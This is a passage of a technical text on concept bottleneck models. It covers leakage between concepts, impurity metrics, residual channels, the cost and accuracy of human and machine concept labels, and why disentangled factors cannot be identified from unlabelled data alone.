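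Researchers distinguish two forms. Let *ĉ*ᵢ be the network's score for concept *i*, *c*ᵢ its true value and *y* the right answer.

- **Leakage between concepts:** the score says more about another concept than the true value does, or I(*ĉ*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) > I(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ).
- **Task leakage:** the score says more about the answer than the true value does, or I(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) > I(*c*ᵢ; *y*).

In the example, true wing colour carries no information about the beak, but the score carries 1 bit. Identifying the species takes 2 bits. True wing colour provides one of them, and the score provides both. Only the information the score carries beyond what the true value carries counts as leakage, so concepts that occur together in the data do not count as leakage for that reason alone.

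Leakage can also cause a correct intervention to produce a wrong prediction. If a user corrects the 0.6 for a bird of species B to 1, the next layer loses the information about the beak and may predict "species A".

### Evidence from knees and digits

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage using the knee X-rays and ten concepts from Koh and colleagues' experiment, but trained each model with only one of the concepts in its bottleneck. If a unit carries only its own concept, the model should do no better than one given the concept's true value.

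| Model | Error with one concept, in grades | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so its single unit must have carried much more than the finding it was named after. In joint training, the network performs better if its concept scores also encode other useful information. The other two models stayed close to the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

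Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. They used two concepts for handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so they could not help tell odd digits from even ones. They trained the concept part first, without the odd-or-even task. A second network that received only its two scores still got 69% of the test digits right, where guessing would give 50%.

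The "4" score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also reflects roughly where the image lies among the other digits. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' position along their main axis of variation, and that position alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In another experiment, the answer was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. Someone who knows the signs of only two numbers can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third decides the answer whenever those two signs differ. A jointly trained model with concepts for only two of the signs reached 0.999. Each of its two concept units predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit carrying only its own concept would score 0.5. Adding a free unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, since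 the unit didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes carried information about the other two. Some leakage remained even when all three concepts had labels.

Concept whitening also leaked information between concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of three digit concepts from any of the whitened axes, even though the axes were uncorrelated. One reason is that uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. Another is that each axis holds a whole map of activations, which the usual purity tests reduce to a single number but the next layer uses in full.

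### Soft scores, hard values and random words

One remedy is to replace soft scores such as 0.9 and 0.6 with hard values of 0 or 1. In the bird example, species A and B then both get a 1, and the information about the beak disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. The model was highly accurate with soft scores, which only leakage can explain, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5 with hard values, the level expected without leakage.

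Sinha and Zhang's survey states the reverse, that hard values leak significantly more, and attributes this finding to work from 2021. This is hard to reconcile with experiments from the same year in which Mahinpei and colleagues traced the leakage to soft scores. Rounding a single network's scores also cannot increase leakage, because rounding can only remove information.

However, hard values do not guarantee purity. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, which divide the images at random, captured more about the data than expected. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images, regardless of what the values are called.

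This suggests testing a method by replacing its concepts with random words and measuring how much accuracy remains. De Santis and colleagues applied this test to their bottlenecks built from sparse autoencoder entries and to an earlier method in which an object detector labels the images. In the earlier method, each concept belongs to certain bird species, and the detector looks for it only in photographs of those species. A unit that learns such labels has therefore nearly learned the species. With random words as concepts, the earlier method came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

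When the researchers labelled every concept on all the photographs, accuracy with random words dropped substantially but stayed far above chance. Their own method did better with real concepts than with random words when each prediction used about three to five concepts. At ten or more, the advantage largely disappeared, because a linear layer can reconstruct the original activations from enough units, whatever the units are named. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck model relies on its named concepts, unless the model is clearly more accurate with them than with random words.

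### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot reveal leakage either. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) constructed two sets of scores for five concepts. In both, a present concept scores between 0.95 and 1 and an absent one between 0 and 0.05. In the pure set, the exact score is random within that range. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 slices, one for each of the 2⁴ combinations of the other four concepts, and placed the score in the matching slice. Both sets have perfect concept accuracy, even though each score in the impure set encodes all five concepts.

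Their oracle impurity score detects this. For every pair of concepts, they train a classifier to predict concept *j* from the network's representation of concept *i*, and another to predict it from the true value of concept *i*. With *k* concepts,

impurity = (2/*k*) × √(Σ (AUC from network − AUC from true value)²)

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each concept with itself. Suppose two concepts are independent, so the true value of one predicts the other with an AUC of 0.5. If each unit predicts its own concept perfectly and the other with an AUC of 0.75, two of the four differences are 0.25 and the impurity is √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35. A perfect match with the true values gives 0, and the maximum is 1. A second measure, the niche impurity score, looks for information spread over several units by testing how well a concept can still be predicted from the units that seem unrelated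 to it.

Other measures estimate the two information inequalities directly. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated these measures for four types of bottleneck model, each trained once. Task leakage was 0.05 in the standard model, 0.10 in the one with a vector for each concept and 0.11 in the one with probability distributions. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts. The fourth model scored only 0.002, but it predicted the answer from the image instead.

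### Training for purity

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, argue that users can interpret a concept only if it matches one of the factors that produced the data. The concept's value should rise or fall steadily with that factor and stay the same when any other factor changes. They pursue this with a variational autoencoder that also receives concept labels.

Marconato and colleagues attribute the result of the digit experiment to unfamiliar data. A model that has learned concepts only from 4s and 5s has no basis for scoring a 3. More labels for 4s and 5s would not help, since even accurate scores for those digits are related to the shapes of the others. GlanceNets therefore do not classify an image if its latent vector is too far from the typical vector of every known class, or if the decoder reconstructs the image badly. They set the thresholds so that 95% of the training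 images pass, and report accuracy comparable to that of other bottleneck models, with better alignment and less leakage. But rejecting unfamiliar images does not address cases like the four bird species, all of which the model saw in training.

Galliamov and colleagues target leakage on familiar images with a method called information-bottleneck training. With *X* for the image, *Z* for an earlier layer, *Ĉ* for the predicted concepts and *Y* for the answer, they maximise

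I(*Z*; *Ĉ*) + I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) − β × I(*X*; *Ĉ*)

The last term penalises concepts for retaining information about the image, while the second rewards them for keeping what helps with the answer. On bird photographs, one version of the penalty had these effects:

| Type of bottleneck model | Oracle impurity | With penalty | Species accuracy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard values, joint training | 4.3% | 2.6% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
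| Hard values, independent training | 3.8% | 3.7% | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| A probability distribution for each concept | 4.3% | 2.6% | 71.8% | 73.4% |
| A vector for each concept | 8.7% | 6.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% |

In three of the four models, impurity fell by between 31% and 41% and accuracy rose slightly, so purer concepts need not make a model less accurate. It is less clear why the method works. In the second model, accuracy rose by almost five percentage points with hardly any change in impurity, and the researchers found that ordinary bottleneck models retained less information about the image than their penalised versions. One of the baselines is also in question, because the impurity scores reported for an ordinary model with soft scores and joint training are identical, including their margins of error, to scores that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had published for artificial data.

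Galliamov and colleagues also removed the half of the concepts that mattered most for identifying the species. The impurity of the first model in the table rose from 4.3% to 15.7%, or to 12.5% with the penalty. When a list lacks concepts that the task needs, the model learns to encode the missing information in the remaining concepts.

### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from such cases that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts must lose accuracy. If the list for the four species contains only wing colour, such a model can narrow each bird down to two species and will be right half the time. To do better, it needs information about the beak.

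Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part *C̄*ᵢ, which a user overwrites when correcting the concept, and a residual *R*ᵢ, which holds other information. With *R* for all the residuals together and −*i* for all concepts except *i*, the conditions are:

- **Sufficiency:** I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residuals contain everything in the image that helps with the answer and is missing from the concepts.
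- **Localisation:** I(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ). The part that the user overwrites contributes as much to the answer as the true concept would.

In the bird example, a residual that holds only beak shape meets both conditions, because it supplies the missing bit and the wing unit still contributes a bit of its own. If the residual also held a copy of wing colour, the wing unit would add no information, and a user's correction to that unit might not change the last layer's output.

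To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the answer after every concept has been set to its true value. If corrections leave the residual intact, the lowest achievable loss is

H(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − I(*Y*; *R* | *C*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training can reduce the loss only by putting more of the missing information into the residual. Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows anyway, because reading a concept from the place where training inserts its true value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, a network trained with this loss but with none for predicting concepts still responded to corrections, and the units chosen for the corrections came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

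The main test used only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. With species-wide labels, the full list is complete by construction, since every species has its own profile of attributes, but the shortened list is not. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independent bottleneck model with one that had 500 additional unlabelled units and the new loss:

| | Independent model | Model with 500 extra units |
|---|---|---|
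| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC for the concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Shared concepts among the five largest weights per species | – | 4.31 of 5 |

The leaky model was far more accurate and predicted the concepts equally well. It also responded well to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected. The last row compares the five units with the largest weights for each species. For comparison, two independent models from different training runs shared 4.45 of the five on average, so the leaky model seems to give the named concepts much the same importance. Without the new loss, the overlap was 2.01, and several leaky models barely responded to corrections.

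These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions, but they do not show that the two models reason alike, because the five largest weights leave out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed units. Those units probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Verghese and colleagues, in a later paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, also proved that corrections can be harmful even when the two conditions are approximately met.

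### Residual channels as a compromise

The 500 extra units form a residual channel. Some models feed such a channel into the last layer alongside the concepts. Others, like Steerling-8B, add its contribution to that of the concepts. With either design, the concept units don't need to carry the missing information, though Mahinpei and colleagues' free unit shows that they may still carry it.

A fixed residual may still reflect a mistake after the user has corrected the concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the correction change the residual too. Their model learns how concept scores and residual values vary together, and describes them with a joint normal distribution. For one concept and one residual value, a correction has this effect:

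expected change in residual = (covariance ÷ variance of concept score) × change in concept score

If a concept score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the residual, raising the score by 2 raises the expected residual by 1. The method needs a moderate relationship between the concepts and the residual. If the residual is independent of the concepts, corrections do not change it, and if it depends on them too closely, it adds little new information. Marcou and colleagues report that, on bird and animal datasets with most of the concepts removed, the method is more accurate than competing models and corrections remain effective. But the learned relationship is a correlation, so it suits corrections better than counterfactuals.

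A residual channel also limits what a user can infer from the concepts. Two photographs with identical concept values can receive different answers, and the user cannot see why. If changing "black wings" barely affects the answer, wing colour may be unimportant, or the residual may contain a copy of it. The user also cannot rule out that the answer came from something irrelevant. For example, a residual could bring back the reliance on backgrounds that bottleneck models reduced in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment.

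Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list can give only a partial explanation in any model, and that reliance on misleading patterns is a general problem of neural networks. The first point overlooks that concepts in a pure but incomplete model fully explain the model's answer, though not the right answer, because the model had nothing else to base its answer on. With a residual, users get a better answer but can no longer be sure that the concepts fully explain it.

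### When purity, accuracy and corrections conflict

Keeping concepts pure adds little error when they cover the task, as they nearly do for knees. The independent model's error there is only slightly higher than the joint model's, even though the joint model leaks much more. Using the true values of all ten concepts reduces the error to 0.16 grades, so both models would gain far more from detecting the findings better than from extra information in the scores.

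When the concept list is incomplete, purity and accuracy conflict, as the gap between 47.6% and 73.3% on birds shows. Penalties such as Galliamov and colleagues' can remove information the task doesn't need, but no training method can make wing colour alone identify four species. Corrections cause a separate problem if the missing information is stored in the scores that users overwrite. Moving that information to a residual and training the model on corrected concepts can largely solve this, so a model can leak and still respond well to corrections.

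How much purity matters depends on what the user needs. A radiologist who wants a more accurate grade, and sometimes corrects a finding, may reasonably accept a residual. An auditor who has to establish that a hospital's label on the X-ray cannot affect the grade should not accept one, because a model that responds well to corrections may still use other information. Adding the missing concepts to the list would serve both users, but someone has to identify and label those concepts first.

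## What concept labels cost and how good they are

Koh and colleagues' bird photographs come from a collection called CUB. Adding one attribute to it takes 11,788 new judgements if every photograph gets its own label, but only 200 if one label per species is enough. Labelling by species, however, gives the same label to birds of the same species that look different. People also have to choose the concepts before labelling, settle disagreements, and start again when the task changes.

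### The arithmetic of the bird labels

Choosing the concepts for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* was easy, because Wah, Branson and colleagues took them from an online tool for identifying birds. There are 28 groups of attributes, such as belly colour, with 312 options in total. Each of the 11,788 images has a yes-or-no label for every option, which makes 3,677,856 labels.

The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They answered one question per group, about 330,000 in total. Wah and colleagues do not give a price, but if each question took five seconds, the work would have taken about 460 hours.

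Five workers marked the position of each body part in a photograph, but only one described the bird's attributes, so nobody can tell whether an unexpected label is a mistake or a correct description of an unusual bird. Koh and colleagues note that the workers were not bird experts and could disagree on whether a belly was red or rufous (reddish brown). The researchers took a majority vote within each species, then dropped every attribute found in fewer than ten species. This left 112 attributes for each of 200 species, reducing the 3.7 million labels to 22,400 values.

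A vote over about 59 photographs cancels out most random mistakes, but it also erases real differences between males and females. Saralajew and colleagues give this as one reason why species-wide labels don't match those for individual photographs, along with hidden body parts. Another reason is plain error, such as describing the tail when only the head is visible. Agreement rose only from 82% to 84% when the researchers kept just the labels that workers had marked as definite, about 55% of the total.

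Yes-or-no labels also hide how sure people are. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), people relabelled some of the photographs by giving each attribute up to 100 points of confidence. Many gave too many points in total to a group of attributes, partly because a bird can have several colours, but probably also because they were overconfident. When people correct a model's concepts, their uncertainty greatly affects the model's accuracy.

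### Labels that need specialists

Crowdworkers can describe a bird's wing, but labelling skin disease requires a doctor. For *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists chose 48 clinical terms, such as "plaque" and "ulcer". One dermatologist then labelled 3,886 images, making 186,528 judgements, about a twentieth of the number for birds. At one minute per image, this would take a specialist about 65 hours.

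Other dermatologists checked samples of the work. One reviewed 323 images and accepted 97.6% of the 1,082 concepts marked as present, but this check could not detect concepts the first dermatologist had missed. In a second check, two dermatologists independently labelled 956 images and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If that figure covers all 48 concepts, it is weak evidence of how well doctors agree on the concepts that are present. The 323 images averaged only 3.35 concepts each, so someone who marked nothing would agree with about 93% of the labels.

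Much of this labelling goes unused. Daneshjou and colleagues left 26 of the 48 concepts out of their experiments because each appeared in fewer than 50 images. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of 18 knee findings, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. Including these rare findings had made the predicted grades less accurate. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) reports that removing near-duplicates leaves only 2,217 of the 3,230 images in SkinCon that came from its main source.

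Settling disagreements takes additional specialist time. Two radiologists graded the arthritis in each knee X-ray, and a third stepped in if they disagreed about whether it had reached grade 2 or whether the grade had changed between visits. If the third reading matched neither of the others, all three met to agree on a grade. Joint-space narrowing also had two readers, but a single radiologist recorded the bone spurs and hardened bone. Most of the concept labels were therefore checked less carefully than the grade they were meant to explain.

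When the task changes, old labels may still save some work. In *Active Annotation Translation*, Branson, Hjörleifsson and Perona (2014) trained a system to translate existing labels into a new kind, such as object outlines into part positions, with help from people. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026), a language model matched doctors' written descriptions to SkinCon's 48 concepts. Together with existing labels, this produced a dataset five times the size of SkinCon. However, missing concepts are hard to interpret, because a doctor who does not mention a scar may have had no reason to.

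### What wrong labels do to a model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from wrong labels by flipping some of the species-wide bird labels at random before training.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
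| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy fell much less than species accuracy because the errors were concentrated in the concepts that most influenced the species prediction. With 20% of labels flipped, about a quarter of the concepts were only 66% accurate on average, while the rest stayed at 99%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in the less accurate group.

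Rare concepts are especially vulnerable to labelling errors. Suppose 10% of photographs show a yellow crown. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, 8% of photographs are correctly labelled as showing one and 18% are wrongly labelled as showing one, so fewer than a third of the positive labels are right. If 40% are flipped, only one in seven positive labels is right.

Real labelling mistakes differ from random flips, and wrong labels can do less damage on other data. On animal photographs, flipping 20% of the labels reduced accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%. Park and colleagues also tried a training method designed to find solutions that still work well when the weights change slightly. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped. But it helped slightly more with none flipped, so it does not specifically repair the damage from wrong labels.

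### How many labels are enough

A network may need far fewer labels if it can learn most of the structure of its data without them. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* by training more than 52,000 models on four collections of simple images, such as coloured shapes in a room. They used either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. In the largest collection, 100 images were about 0.01% of the data.

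Their first approach was to train 36 variational autoencoders without labels and then use the labels to choose the best one. One of the scores they used for this is the mutual information gap. For a concept *c*, it compares the unit that carries the most information about *c* with the runner-up:

gap = (I(*c*; best unit) − I(*c*; second-best unit)) ÷ H(*c*)

In the first toy network for knee X-rays, both units carry half a bit about the bone spur, so the gap is 0. If one unit encoded the spur and the other encoded the narrow joint, the gap would be 1. With this score, 100 labels were enough to identify well-disentangled models.

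The second approach added the labels to the training loss. With 100 labels, it beat the first approach in 70.5% of comparisons. It kept an advantage when the labels were coarse or when 10% of the values were random, but not when only two of the factors had labels. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling many concepts roughly rather than a few precisely.

These savings depend on favourable conditions. The researchers knew every factor that produced the images, and the factors varied independently, which is not true of images of birds or knees. Training 36 models and keeping only one also replaces some of the labelling work with extra computation.

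Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, got less hopeful results on two of the same collections. Concept bottleneck models needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60%. The results probably differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Kazhdan and colleagues required the model to predict exact values, such as one of 40 rotations, and a model can have a separate unit for rotation without being able to predict the exact value. They also extracted concepts from an already trained network using only 500 labelled images, about 1% of the total, but this worked well only for concepts that mattered to the network's original task.

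Another way to save labels is to ask for the most useful ones first. In *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, Wah, Branson and colleagues built a system that identifies birds by asking a person the most informative question at each step. If four species are equally likely, a question that splits them into two pairs removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while one that picks out a single species removes 0.81 bits on average. Park and colleagues similarly start corrections with the concepts the model predicts with the least confidence. Neither approach will find a model's high-confidence mistakes.

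### Ruling out wrong concepts

Researchers sometimes try to avoid concept labels by giving the network a known rule that connects the concepts to the answer. The network then has to find concepts that give the right answer under that rule, but the wrong concepts may also give the right answer. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, call these wrong solutions reasoning shortcuts and count them.

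In their example, an input contains three bits, and the answer is whether an odd number of them are 1. There are eight combinations of bits, four for each answer. A network can read any combination as any of the four with the same answer and never make a mistake on the task. That gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions, only one of which reads every bit correctly. Requiring the network to rebuild the input from its concepts forces it to keep different combinations apart, which leaves 4! × 4! = 576 solutions. Labels for all three bits reduce the number further:

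| Labelled combinations | Solutions without rebuilding the input | Solutions with rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 of 8 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 of 8 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 of 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

The table assumes that the labels are divided equally between the two answers. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the number of labels needed grows linearly with the number of combinations. Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations, from eight with three concepts to 1,024 with ten, so the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

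The result depends on the network being able to treat every combination as a separate case. If a separate part of the network reads each bit, the network can get the right answers only by reading all three bits correctly or by reversing exactly two of them. A single fully labelled example is enough to identify the correct one of these four solutions. Marconato and colleagues therefore suggest combining well-chosen labels with restrictions on the network, such as disentanglement. Building in the right structure can reduce the cost of labelling, if someone knows what that structure is.

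### Machine labels against human ones

AI models are the most direct way to cut the cost of labelling. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from AI models with reference labels on three datasets: computer-generated shapes, celebrity faces and the CUB birds. Every model used the same list of concepts, so that poor labels could not be confused with a poor choice of concepts. The table shows precision (the share of positive labels that were right), followed by recall (the share of real occurrences that the model found).

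| Labelling model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst for the shapes, although concepts such as "red floor" are easy for people. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data. The good results on birds call for some caution because the reference labels came from crowdworkers, not bird experts. LLaVA's prompt also had a slot for the image's class, and a model given the species can predict its typical attributes without using the image.

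The researchers then trained bottleneck models on the different labels. The next table gives the F1 score for the task, then a score for how well the model predicted the concepts.

| Source of labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| CLIP, label-free bottleneck | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
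| CLIP, Language in a Bottle | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as an AUC, but many values are far below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so comparing the models with one another is safer than interpreting any one value. The label-free bottleneck learned much worse concepts than the model with reference labels, yet its task score was nearly as high on birds and higher on faces, so the difference in concept quality can't be seen from task scores alone.

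Human labels did not prevent leakage either. On faces, the model with reference labels had a leakage score of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as Language in a Bottle, while the models with labels from LLaVA and Grounding DINO scored more than 0.9. On birds, the model with reference labels leaked the most, but its score was only 0.10.

AI models may improve and their labels may get cheaper. Debole and colleagues think improvement is likely but warn that larger models need much more computation. They tested CLIP and other fairly small models, so their results provide little evidence about the best current systems. Prices are already low. De Santis and colleagues paid 16 cents per concept for GPT-4.1, and at that rate, marking 112 attributes in 1,000 photographs would cost about $18.

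Better models may still infer attributes from what is typical of a class. *SUB* (2025) tests this with 38,400 generated images of birds that have one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Leading vision-language models could not reliably detect the changed attributes, and neither could bottleneck models trained on human labels, including labels for individual photographs. Newer systems may do better, but an attribute label is most useful for exceptions like these, because the species alone would give the wrong answer.

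People therefore still need to check a sample of machine labels. For each attribute, 400 random judgements are enough to estimate agreement to within five percentage points. Checking 112 attributes would take 44,800 judgements, about 3% of the number needed to label every photograph by hand. But if an attribute appears in only 10% of photographs, the sample will contain about 40 examples of it, and the estimate of the share the machine finds could be off by 15 points. Rare concepts need larger or better-chosen samples, and in medicine a specialist would have to label them.

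## Why unlabelled data do not single out the human concepts

Finding human concepts from unlabelled data alone would be much cheaper than using labels, because even labels written by AI models need people to check them. But many different sets of concepts can account for the same data equally well. Researchers therefore need suitable assumptions to make the concepts identifiable, which means that the data and the assumptions together determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering.

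### Two descriptions of the same X-rays

Suppose two independent factors determine every knee X-ray: the size of the bone spurs, *z*₁, and the narrowing of the joint, *z*₂. Each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new factors:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

*u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

The new factors each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one.

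If a decoder *g* turns spur size and narrowing into an X-ray, a second decoder can start from the new factors and undo the rotation:

*g*′(*u*₁, *u*₂) = *g*((*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2, (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2)

Both decoders produce the same X-rays equally often. But raising *u*₁ by 1 increases both spur size and narrowing by 0.71, so *u*₁ is not a concept that a radiologist would use. No number of unlabelled X-rays can show which description is right. Penalising total correlation doesn't help, because both decoders have a total correlation of zero. Decoders made with other angles of rotation also produce the same X-rays equally often, so there are infinitely many such descriptions.

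Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. Take two or more independent factors **z** whose joint distribution has a density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* such that *f*(**z**) has the same distribution as **z**, while almost everywhere

∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*

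so every new factor depends on every old one. A method that sees only the data cannot tell the two sets apart, and whichever it finds, it is entangled with respect to the other.

Rotation alone does not work for most other distributions, but one can convert each factor to a normal distribution, rotate the pair and convert back. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the values 0.84 and 0.5 correspond to 1 and 0 on the normal scale. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, which correspond to 0.76 and 0.76 on the original scale.

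Yes-or-no concepts have no density, so the theorem does not cover them, but they can be ambiguous too. In the toy network for knee X-rays, total correlation was lower when separate units represented the spur and the narrow joint than when they represented the sum and difference of the two. If each finding occurs independently in half the knees, total correlation would be equally low with one unit for the spur and another for "exactly one of the two findings is present". These two properties are also independent, and together they contain the same information as the original two findings.

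Similar results are much older. Independent component analysis tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones. This is possible for linear mixtures if the sources are not normally distributed. For the nonlinear case, Locatello and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that infinitely many solutions produce independent components in this case. Locatello and colleagues' theorem adds an explicit way to construct solutions that are completely entangled with one another.

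The theorem makes no assumptions about how the data arise, so it does not rule out success in practice. It means that a method needs built-in preferences for particular solutions, and that the data must have a structure that makes those solutions the right ones.

### The test on 12,000 models

Variational autoencoders do have such preferences, and they had separated factors such as the width and leg style of chairs. Locatello and colleagues tested how reliably this happens by training 12,600 models, using six methods at six penalty strengths on seven collections of simple images, with 50 random seeds for each combination. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The researchers knew the true factors behind the images but used them only to score the results.

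The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A run with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

This would matter less if people could recognise a good run without labels. However, scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. The researchers also tried using labels from one dataset to choose a method and penalty strength for another. They then compared a new run using this choice with a randomly selected model. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well:

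| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure of disentanglement | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Settings chosen on one dataset did only slightly better than chance on another, and even with good settings, researchers still have to choose a random seed. A later experiment with 100 labelled images suggests that a few labels can solve this problem when the factors are simple and known.

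The penalties generally made the values that the network samples for the factors less dependent on one another. But for most methods, the factors' means unexpectedly became more dependent as the penalty grew, and researchers normally use these means as the representation.

### Whether separate factors help with later tasks

Locatello and colleagues tested the common argument that a later task should need fewer examples if each factor already has its own unit. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have a higher ratio. They advise caution, since few of their models were well disentangled and they tested only one kind of task.

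van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, chose a harder task and found a benefit. Their puzzles resemble those in intelligence tests. A three-by-three grid of pictures has its last picture missing, and the network has to choose the right one from six. To do so, it must work out which properties stay the same along each row, such as the colour of an object. The researchers trained 3,600 networks on these puzzles, using representations from 360 autoencoders.

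Early in training, networks with more disentangled representations were more accurate. Disentanglement predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did, so the arrangement of the information mattered as well as its amount. By the end of training, this relationship had largely disappeared, presumably because the networks had learned to work with entangled representations. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with another kind of autoencoder and also found a benefit only when there were few examples.

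"Few" is relative here, since each training step used 32 new puzzles and the benefit was clearest during the first 20,000 steps, or 640,000 puzzles. The researchers also wrote the puzzles' rules in terms of the same factors that the disentanglement scores measure, which favours representations that separate them. The result is good evidence that disentanglement can speed up learning when a task depends on relations between known factors, but it provides little evidence about tasks whose relevant factors are unknown.

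### What makes the factors identifiable

Side information can reveal which description is right. *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (2021) describes a general framework by Hyvärinen and others in which researchers observe an additional variable for each example, and the factors are independent once its value is known. In the knee example, this could be the patient's age group. Suppose that spur size has a variance of 4 among older patients, while narrowing still has a variance of 1. The covariance of the rotated factors in this group is

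(4 − 1)/2 = 1.5

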